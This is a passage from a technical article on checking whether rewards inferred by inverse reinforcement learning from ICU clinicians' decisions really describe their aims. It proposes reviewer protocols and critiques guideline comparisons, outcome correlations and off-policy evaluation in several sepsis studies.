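Approval can also be partly circular. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez chose their five measurements in consultation with clinicians and took the idea of ranges from interviews with intensivists. A reviewer who agrees that blood pressure and urine output matter, and that ranges are a natural way to think about them, is partly repeating the advice that shaped the method. Approval of the cut-offs and the ordering is better evidence, because the method could have got those wrong. The physicians in *POETREE* weren't entirely separate from the research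 either, since one of them helped turn a published guideline into a starting tree for a variant of the method.

### Decoys, written predictions and rankings

A blinded comparison with decoy rewards can measure how easily reviewers approve a wrong reward. Researchers mix the inferred reward with others in the same format and ask which one best describes the unit's aims. Decoys with obvious faults, such as a score that improves as the patient nears coma, only test whether reviewers are paying attention. Better decoys would include:

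- a reward with a different emphasis that matches decisions about as well
- a reward inferred after shuffling the treatments among patients, so that anything sensible in it comes from the method and not from clinicians' decisions
- a second run of the same method with a different random seed, to see whether reviewers endorse one run and reject another
- a textbook reward written by an outside specialist

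If most reviewers choose the textbook reward, the inferred one may be wrong, or the reviewers may be describing how they would like to practise. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can ask reviewers separately whether the reward describes what the unit does and whether it describes what the unit should do.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) used this kind of line-up to test whether 32 British family doctors could recognise their own prescribing policy among their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had computed from their decisions. Colleagues' policies make good decoys because each describes a real doctor, so reviewers can't find the right answer just by choosing whichever policy looks sensible.

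Written predictions guard against explanations made up afterwards. Before the intensivist saw the cut-off of 47, he could have written down the value he expected and the range he would accept. If he had accepted only 55 to 65, 47 would have been a failed prediction. He could still have offered his explanation, but the researchers would have had to test it before counting the cut-off in the reward's favour. Asking the misinformed doctors in the simulation how sure they needed to be before stopping would have favoured 90% over 70%.

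In a ranking task, reviewers compare two complete patient courses and say which went better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* explains that preference-based methods learn rewards from such comparisons. Researchers can also use the comparisons to test a reward inferred from decisions, as long as they don't use the same ones to fit it.

Not every pair of patients can distinguish between rival rewards. The pair in the section on simulated patients, who both recover after one step, one with a vasopressor and one without, separates the drug-liking, neutral and drug-averse rewards. If the patient without the drug takes two steps to recover instead, all three rewards favour the faster recovery, with totals of −0.1 against −4.4, −4.1 against −7.8, and −6.7 against −10.0. Researchers should therefore compute the totals beforehand and use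 the pairs on which rival rewards differ.

### Choice experiments

Researchers can also ask people about their preferences in a separate survey and compare the answers with the inferred reward. In a discrete choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between hypothetical options whose features vary, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them.

In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) compared inferred preferences with the results of a choice experiment, though for patients rather than clinicians. They used the records of 1,026 patients at an immunology clinic in Brisbane, which booked each appointment by video or in person. From whether patients attended, they inferred a score between −1 and 1 for each kind of appointment. Video scored −0.71 and in-person −0.76, a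 small but statistically significant difference in favour of video. The choice experiment, done separately with a similar group of patients, had also found a general preference for video.

The survey is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the IRL model's assumptions, but the two agree only on the direction of one preference, which an uninformative reward would get right half the time. The model also predicted that patients were slightly more likely to miss a video appointment than an in-person one (a ratio of 1.02), which fits poorly with the preference for video and contradicts an earlier analysis of the same data.

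Results for subgroups are even weaker. Privately paying patients had the strongest inferred preference for video, but there were only eight of them. Their score for in-person appointments was −1.00 with an uncertainty of zero, probably because the researchers set a lower limit of −1 on the scores. Eight patients are too few to determine a preference that precisely. Clinic experts also estimated how patients move between appointments and out of the clinic, so the inferred scores depend partly on those estimates.

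A version for clinicians could borrow from vignette studies, in which doctors respond to structured invented cases. Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008), in *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, reviewed studies that use these responses to estimate how much weight clinicians give to each piece of information. The big advantage of invented cases over hospital records is that researchers can control how the facts are correlated. Evans and colleagues, for example, generated their 130 patients so that no two facts were strongly correlated. Researchers could similarly vary systolic and mean blood pressure separately to find out which one doctors care about.

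Asking doctors which of two completed courses of treatment is better gives more direct evidence of the reward than asking what treatment they would give. The second question only produces more decisions, with the same ambiguity about the reward behind them. Weights fitted to these answers can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without necessarily showing what the doctor was thinking, as *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* acknowledges.

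### A protocol that could reject a wrong reward

Researchers could combine these checks into a single review, and fix the rule for failure at each step before anyone sees the reward.

1. Refit the reward many times with different random seeds. Show reviewers only the scores and orderings that stay the same, in a simple equivalent form. If nothing clinically interesting is stable, stop here.
2. Recruit about 12 clinicians, including some who worked in the unit when the decisions were made. Exclude anyone who helped to choose the measurements.
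3. Have each reviewer write down the expected cut-offs, an acceptable range for each, and any aims the reward should include. The reward fails on a cut-off if most reviewers' ranges exclude it, and is incomplete if it can't express an aim that most of them list, such as keeping doses low.
4. Ask reviewers to rank pairs of finished courses on which the inferred reward and its rivals disagree, with a few pairs repeated to see how consistent each reviewer is. The reward fails if a rival agrees with the panel clearly more often.
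5. Put the inferred reward in a blinded line-up with three decoys. A reviewer who guesses will choose it 25% of the time, and 7 or more of 12 guessing reviewers would do so only about 1.4% of the time. The reward fails if fewer than 7 choose it.
6. Reveal which reward is which, and collect explanations for any mismatches. Treat each one as a hypothesis to test on the records, like the idea that doctors treat a pressure of 55 to avoid one of 47.

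How often a reward agrees with reviewers' rankings should be compared with how often the reviewers agree with each other. If two clinicians agree on only 70% of pairs, a reward that agrees with each of them on 68% is doing about as well as another colleague would. If they agree on barely more than half, the unit probably has no single set of aims for a reward to describe, or the pairs are too hard to judge.

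Chang and colleagues' linear reward should fail the comparison with doctors' written predictions, since few doctors would expect treatment for low blood pressure to aim for a lower systolic pressure. The three vasopressor rewards would pass every check on the policy, and only the rankings or a direct question about doses could distinguish them. A correct reward might also fail if it reflected a habit that the reviewers don't recognise in themselves. The workload is realistic, since the Plymouth doctors each rated 130 cases and then gave an interview.

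## Comparison with guidelines and patient outcomes

Researchers can also compare an inferred reward with published guidelines and with patient outcomes. Neither check needs a panel of clinicians. Both mainly test whether pursuing the reward would be good for patients, and are much weaker tests of whether the clinicians in the records were pursuing it.

### How to score agreement with a guideline

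If the reward has a separate curve for each measurement, researchers check whether each curve peaks inside the range that guidelines recommend and falls near the limits of that range. If the reward is a weighted sum, they check whether the largest weights belong to the variables that guidelines name, and whether the signs of the weights make sense.

Either score should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the recorded mean arterial pressures run from 40 to 120 mmHg and the recommended range is 65 to 100. The recommended range covers 35 of the 80 units, so a reward peak placed at random would fall inside it 44% of the time. For a measurement such as lactate, where lower is better, a linear reward with a random slope would have the correct sign half the time. A meaningless reward with 16 measurements could therefore agree with the guidelines on seven or eight of them.

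### Fever, white cells and antibiotics

Bica and colleagues also applied counterfactual IRL, which uses a weighted sum of predicted measurements as the reward, to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care. Reducing temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white-cell count, which usually rises during infection. The policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the best of the other four IRL methods. The comparison didn't include behavioural cloning or a rule that repeats the previous decision. Such a rule might also have scored well, because a course of antibiotics usually lasts for days.

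Bica and colleagues wrote that the two largest weights correspond to known medical guidelines. They cited "Fever in the ICU" and an article on inhaled antibiotics for airway infections, so they seem to have meant general clinical knowledge rather than official recommendations. They explained that fever and a high white-cell count suggest infection, and that leaving a serious infection untreated is often riskier than giving unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors also tend to stop antibiotics once both measurements return to normal.

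The large weight on temperature explains when doctors prescribe antibiotics, but the reward is supposed to represent what they hope to achieve. Doctors give antibiotics to clear an infection, and they use temperature to judge whether the infection is still there. Under a reward that mostly favours a lower temperature, a drug that reduced the fever but had no effect on the bacteria would score nearly as well as an antibiotic. The weighted sum also keeps increasing as temperature falls, although an abnormally low temperature can be a sign of sepsis. The inferred weights agree with clinical knowledge about the signs of infection, but this is only weak evidence that they describe the doctors' aims.

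### A clinician-designed reward as a stand-in for the truth

For hypotension patients, Chang and colleagues compared their curved reward with one that clinicians had designed for an earlier study by Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. They called the designed reward their ground truth for two of the 29 measurements, mean arterial pressure and lactate, and the two rewards had much the same shape for both.

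A designed reward already has the form of a reward, so researchers can compare the curves directly. But it reflects what its designers thought a program should pursue. The Boston doctors whose decisions are in MIMIC may have wanted something else, and they had no part in checking the designed reward. It also covers two measurements, and most clinicians would agree on the right direction for each.

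For the other measurements, Chang and colleagues compared the curves with normal ranges, which they called clinical guidelines. They took most of the ranges from health websites such as Healthline, Mayo Clinic and WebMD, and one from Wikipedia. Normal ranges describe healthy people and can differ a lot from treatment guidelines, which recommend targets for sick people.

For example, the list of normal ranges gives 70 to 100 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. In the current international sepsis guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the panel recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg over higher targets for adults in septic shock. It adds that nobody can hold the pressure at exactly 65, so clinicians should keep it within a reasonable range, such as 5 mmHg either side. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), which sponsors the guideline, lists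 the recommendations in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026).

A reward that kept rising as blood pressure went from 65 to 100 would agree with the normal range but conflict with the sepsis guideline above 70. This is partly because a pressure of 90 is fine in someone who maintains it unaided, but reaching it in septic shock can take a lot of vasopressor. A reward that scores only the patient's next state can't account for the dose.

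Lactate raises a similar problem. The guideline suggests measuring it repeatedly to guide treatment, but advises against simply continuing fluids until it is normal. A program trained on a reward that penalizes every value above 2, the top of the normal range, might keep giving fluids until lactate is normal, even though the reward has the right threshold.

### When practice departs from the guideline

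An inferred reward is meant to describe what clinicians were trying to do, which may differ from what guidelines recommend. The Edinburgh patients on vasopressors described earlier averaged 77.6 mmHg, although most patients in that study had a written target of 65, and the Canadian patients averaged 75. Both averages are above 70 mmHg, the top of the current guideline's suggested range. A reward that peaked at 65 would agree with the guideline and with most of the Edinburgh targets but would not explain why the patients' pressures were so much higher.

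Prescott and colleagues published the new guideline, with its lower range for older patients, in March 2026, years after the last treatment recorded in MIMIC-IV, so the doctors in that dataset couldn't have been following it. Researchers who want to know what the doctors were aiming for should use the guideline in force when the decisions were made, while those choosing an objective for new software should use the current one.

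Most of the guideline's 129 statements can't be compared with a typical inferred reward. Many concern actions and their timing, such as giving antimicrobial drugs within an hour of recognizing septic shock, or at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours. A reward that scores only blood pressure and lactate doesn't cover these. The panel makes no recommendation on some other questions. For example, it found insufficient evidence on methylene blue, a drug that some doctors use when other treatments for shock have failed. Among the panelists, 69% said they never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes use it, and the rest usually or almost always do. If the experts who wrote the guideline differ this much, the guideline can't show what a particular unit's doctors prefer.

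Suppose the guideline target is 65 mmHg. One unit keeps patients on vasopressors near 65, and another keeps them near 78. A researcher infers a reward from each unit's records, and each reward may or may not peak near the target. That gives four cases:

| | Unit keeps pressure near 65 | Unit keeps pressure near 78 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward peaks near 65** | Clinicians may want 65, or nurses may be following a standing order | Clinicians may want 65 and be slow to reduce the dose, but the method may also favour textbook values |
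| **Reward peaks near 78** | The reward is probably wrong, or reward shaping has moved the peak | The reward may correctly describe a unit that departs from the guideline |

If clinicians follow the guideline, a correct reward should agree with it. This agreement adds little, because the recorded pressures already show that the unit keeps patients near 65 mmHg. It also doesn't show whether clinicians are trying to protect the organs or habitually following an order, since both lead to the same doses. Disagreement is more informative here because it needs an explanation.

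If practice departs from the guideline, scoring a reward by its agreement with the guideline can be misleading. Suppose the guideline recommends 65 but the unit's practice is closer to 78. A reward that peaks near 78 scores poorly even though it describes the unit accurately. A reward that peaks near 65 scores well, but a method that assumes soft-optimal clinicians would normally have inferred a preference for 78, so the agreement may come from something else, such as the ranges that the researcher built into the reward.

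A better test would apply the same method to both units and check whether the peak moves. If it stays at 65, the method is probably returning textbook values whatever the clinicians do. Researchers could also compare rewards from before and after a guideline change, as *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed to do for doctors' policies. A reward that changed at the same time as practice would be better evidence than one that matched a guideline once.

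### Which matches get reported

A researcher who looks for agreement after seeing the reward will usually find some. If Bica and colleagues had found the largest weights on lactate and blood pressure instead, they could have cited sepsis articles that support those. Chang and colleagues plotted 16 of their 29 measurements in the main text and all 29 in the supplement. Where the curved reward agreed with a normal range, they credited it with capturing the clinical threshold. They attributed two of the clear mismatches, described earlier, to artefacts of the method. They may be right each time, but a reward can hardly fail this kind of test, because mismatches can be explained away while matches still count as support.

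At least one match with the guidelines may result from mismatched units. Chang and colleagues report that the curved reward for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of a waste product that the kidneys remove, drops sharply around 8, similar to the guideline. They list a normal range of 2.1 to 8.5, which is in millimoles per litre. American hospitals usually report the test in milligrams per decilitre, where the same range is about 6 to 24. Unless Chang and colleagues converted the values, their reward penalizes many normal results and only appears to agree with the guideline.

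Researchers can avoid most of these problems by listing every measurement, its units, the recommended range and its source before they fit the reward. They can then report all the results next to those for a reward inferred from shuffled treatments, like the decoy suggested for clinicians' reviews.

### Do patients with a higher reward do better?

Another check adds up the inferred reward over each patient's stay and compares the totals with survival. Sicker patients have worse measurements and are more likely to die, so a reward that only ranked patients by how sick they are would pass this check, just as it would pass the intensivist's review.

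*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, published in April 2026, includes a more careful version of this check. Its reward comes from discharge summaries, not from clinicians' treatment decisions. The researchers used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. Patients who died got 1 or 2, and those who recovered well got 5. It also rated how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.
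2. The researchers paired stays that had different scores.
3. They trained a neural network to score the patient's state and treatment in each four-hour step, so that the better stay in each pair tended to get the higher total.

The third step starts from a standard model of comparisons. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards of two stays, the probability that stay $i$ is the better one is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{\exp(R_i) + \exp(R_j)}$$

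so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. The training gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in scores and to informative summaries. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with them was 0.910, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.917).

The table shows how strongly the total reward for a stay correlated with outcomes, for this reward and several alternatives.

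| Reward | Days without organ support in first week | Death in hospital | Vasopressor use | Better discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Early-warning score and survival | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

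The control with shuffled scores shows that the training procedure doesn't produce the correlations by itself. But the language model had instructions to reserve the two lowest scores for patients who died and to consider discharge location, so the correlations with death and discharge destination are partly a check that the network learned its labels. These correlations also don't adjust for how sick the patients were.

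The study then trained a policy on each reward and measured how far the doctors' doses were from the policy's recommendations. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity at the start. For the policy trained on discharge summaries, each standard deviation of extra distance went with 0.84 fewer days without organ support in the first week and about 60% higher odds of death. They found a similar pattern, with smaller effects, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They note that these are associations and don't prove that following the policy would help.

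Even a useless policy, such as one that never gives fluids or vasopressors, could produce similar results. Its distance from the doctors' treatment is the dose they gave. Sicker patients get higher doses, so deaths would rise with distance, and the policy would seem to save lives. Adjusting for severity at the start removes only part of this bias, because patients who get worse later also get more treatment. The same bias would appear in Amsterdam if doctors there also give sicker patients more treatment.

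The policy in the study tends to recommend minimal doses for milder cases and moderate fluids with selective vasopressor use for severe ones. Its largest advantage over the other policies was in treatment burden, since patients whose treatment was further from its recommendations received more fluids and vasopressors. Much of that result follows from the policy's preference for low doses, because a patient whose treatment differs from a low recommended dose has usually received more.

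The study also tested a policy that chose doses at random, and its distance from the doses patients received was only weakly related to outcomes. That control doesn't rule out the problem. With five dose levels, a random choice is on average 2 levels from both the lowest and the highest dose and 1.2 levels from the middle one, so the distance doesn't rise steadily with the dose. A policy that always gives the lowest dose would be a better control.

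### Estimating how a policy would perform

To find out whether a reward leads to good treatment, researchers would like to know how patients would fare under a policy trained on it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of patients whom clinicians treated differently. The most basic version, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done:

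$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \omega_{kt}\,\gamma^t r_{kt}, \qquad \omega_{kt} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{ki} \mid s_{ki})}{\pi_{\text{clinicians}}(a_{ki} \mid s_{ki})}$$

Here $k$ is the number of patients. If the new policy would give a vasopressor 90% of the time in some state and the clinicians gave it 60% of the time, a patient who received it gets a weight of 1.5 for that step. The patient's overall weight is the product of the step weights so far in the stay. If the new policy would never have given a treatment that the patient received, the overall weight is zero from then on.

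This leaves very few useful records. Suppose a policy always picks one action and matches 70% of clinicians' decisions, independently at each step. With hourly steps, the chance of matching for a whole day is $0.7^{24}$, or about 1 in 5,200. A database of 14,000 patients would contain fewer than three such patients on average, each with an enormous weight. Doubly robust estimators reduce this problem by starting with a model's predictions and using the weights only to correct its errors. But the result then depends more on the model, which is unreliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) that the quality of these estimates degrades severely when the recommended action is rare in the records.

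Even many matching records would not help if doctors know something that the database leaves out. Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state are actually much sicker, and their doctors can tell. A drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among the sicker patients and from 10% to 5% among the others. Doctors give it to 90% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others. In the records, 36.5% of treated patients die, against 14% of untreated ones. The drug helps both groups, but a policy that withholds it will look much safer.

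Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated the mortality of policies trained on inferred rewards, using 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The rewards scored hour-to-hour changes in a few indicators, and inverse reinforcement learning set the weights. Two of the indicators, blood oxygen and clotting time, came from a separate model that looked for the best predictors of death. They estimated each policy's long-run value with a doubly robust method. To convert that value to a death rate, they grouped recorded patient states by value, calculated the proportion of patients in each group who had died, and read the policy's mortality off the resulting curve.

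The best policy had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, against 14.5% for the clinicians. Its reward combined blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time. A reward with only blood pressure and lactate gave the highest estimated mortality, 17.2%. Chang and colleagues' clinician-designed reward uses those same two measurements, so measurements that clinicians endorse can do badly when checked against outcomes.

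There are several reasons to doubt the 3.2-point improvement. Patients in higher-value states died less often under the clinicians' care, probably in part because they were less ill to begin with. Using this curve to predict a new policy's mortality assumes that treatment which raises a patient's value lowers the risk of death by the amount the curve shows. The learned policies also used about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians, and hidden differences in severity would make lower doses look better than they are. The confidence intervals, about half a percentage point on either side, don't account for these errors.

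Comparing rewards this way is also awkward because each reward has its own scale. The discharge-summary study avoided off-policy estimates for this reason. Yu and Huang list one value for the clinicians, although each of their seven rewards would normally give a different one.

A partial remedy is to evaluate each policy under rewards other than the one it was trained on. Roggeveen and colleagues did this for ventilator settings, using 1,118 intensive-care admissions of patients with COVID-19. Their hand-written reward combined short-term measures of breathing with longer-term results such as survival and length of stay. They trained policies under six balances between the two parts, then evaluated each policy under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation, but 44% of those were suboptimal when the balance changed. With so many policies and so few patients,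 some of the early successes were probably luck. The same check would be useful for an inferred reward because its weights are uncertain, but it can't remove a bias that affects every version of the estimate.

### A good objective that nobody held

Comparing a reward with patient outcomes can provide some evidence about doctors' aims. Doctors generally want their patients to recover, so if the total reward were higher for patients who died, the researcher should suspect that a sign is wrong, as in Chang and colleagues' linear reward. Once a reward passes that test, better outcomes are only weak evidence of what the doctors wanted. Yu and Huang's best policy may have done well because clotting time predicts death, whether or not any doctor chose fluids with clotting time in mind. A reward learned from discharge summaries reflects how a stay looked afterwards, scored by rules that the researchers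 wrote, while a doctor adjusting a dose during the stay may have had a narrower goal.

An inferred reward can also describe the doctors' aims accurately and still fail a check against patient outcomes. Suppose a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop vasopressors and focus on comfort, and the patient dies that night. The discharge-summary method would score the stay 1 or 2, and any estimate based on survival would count it as a failure, although the doctors did what they intended. Even a randomised trial of the inferred reward, which would remove the bias from hidden severity, would only show whether patients do better when doctors or software pursue that reward, not whether it matches the doctors' aims.
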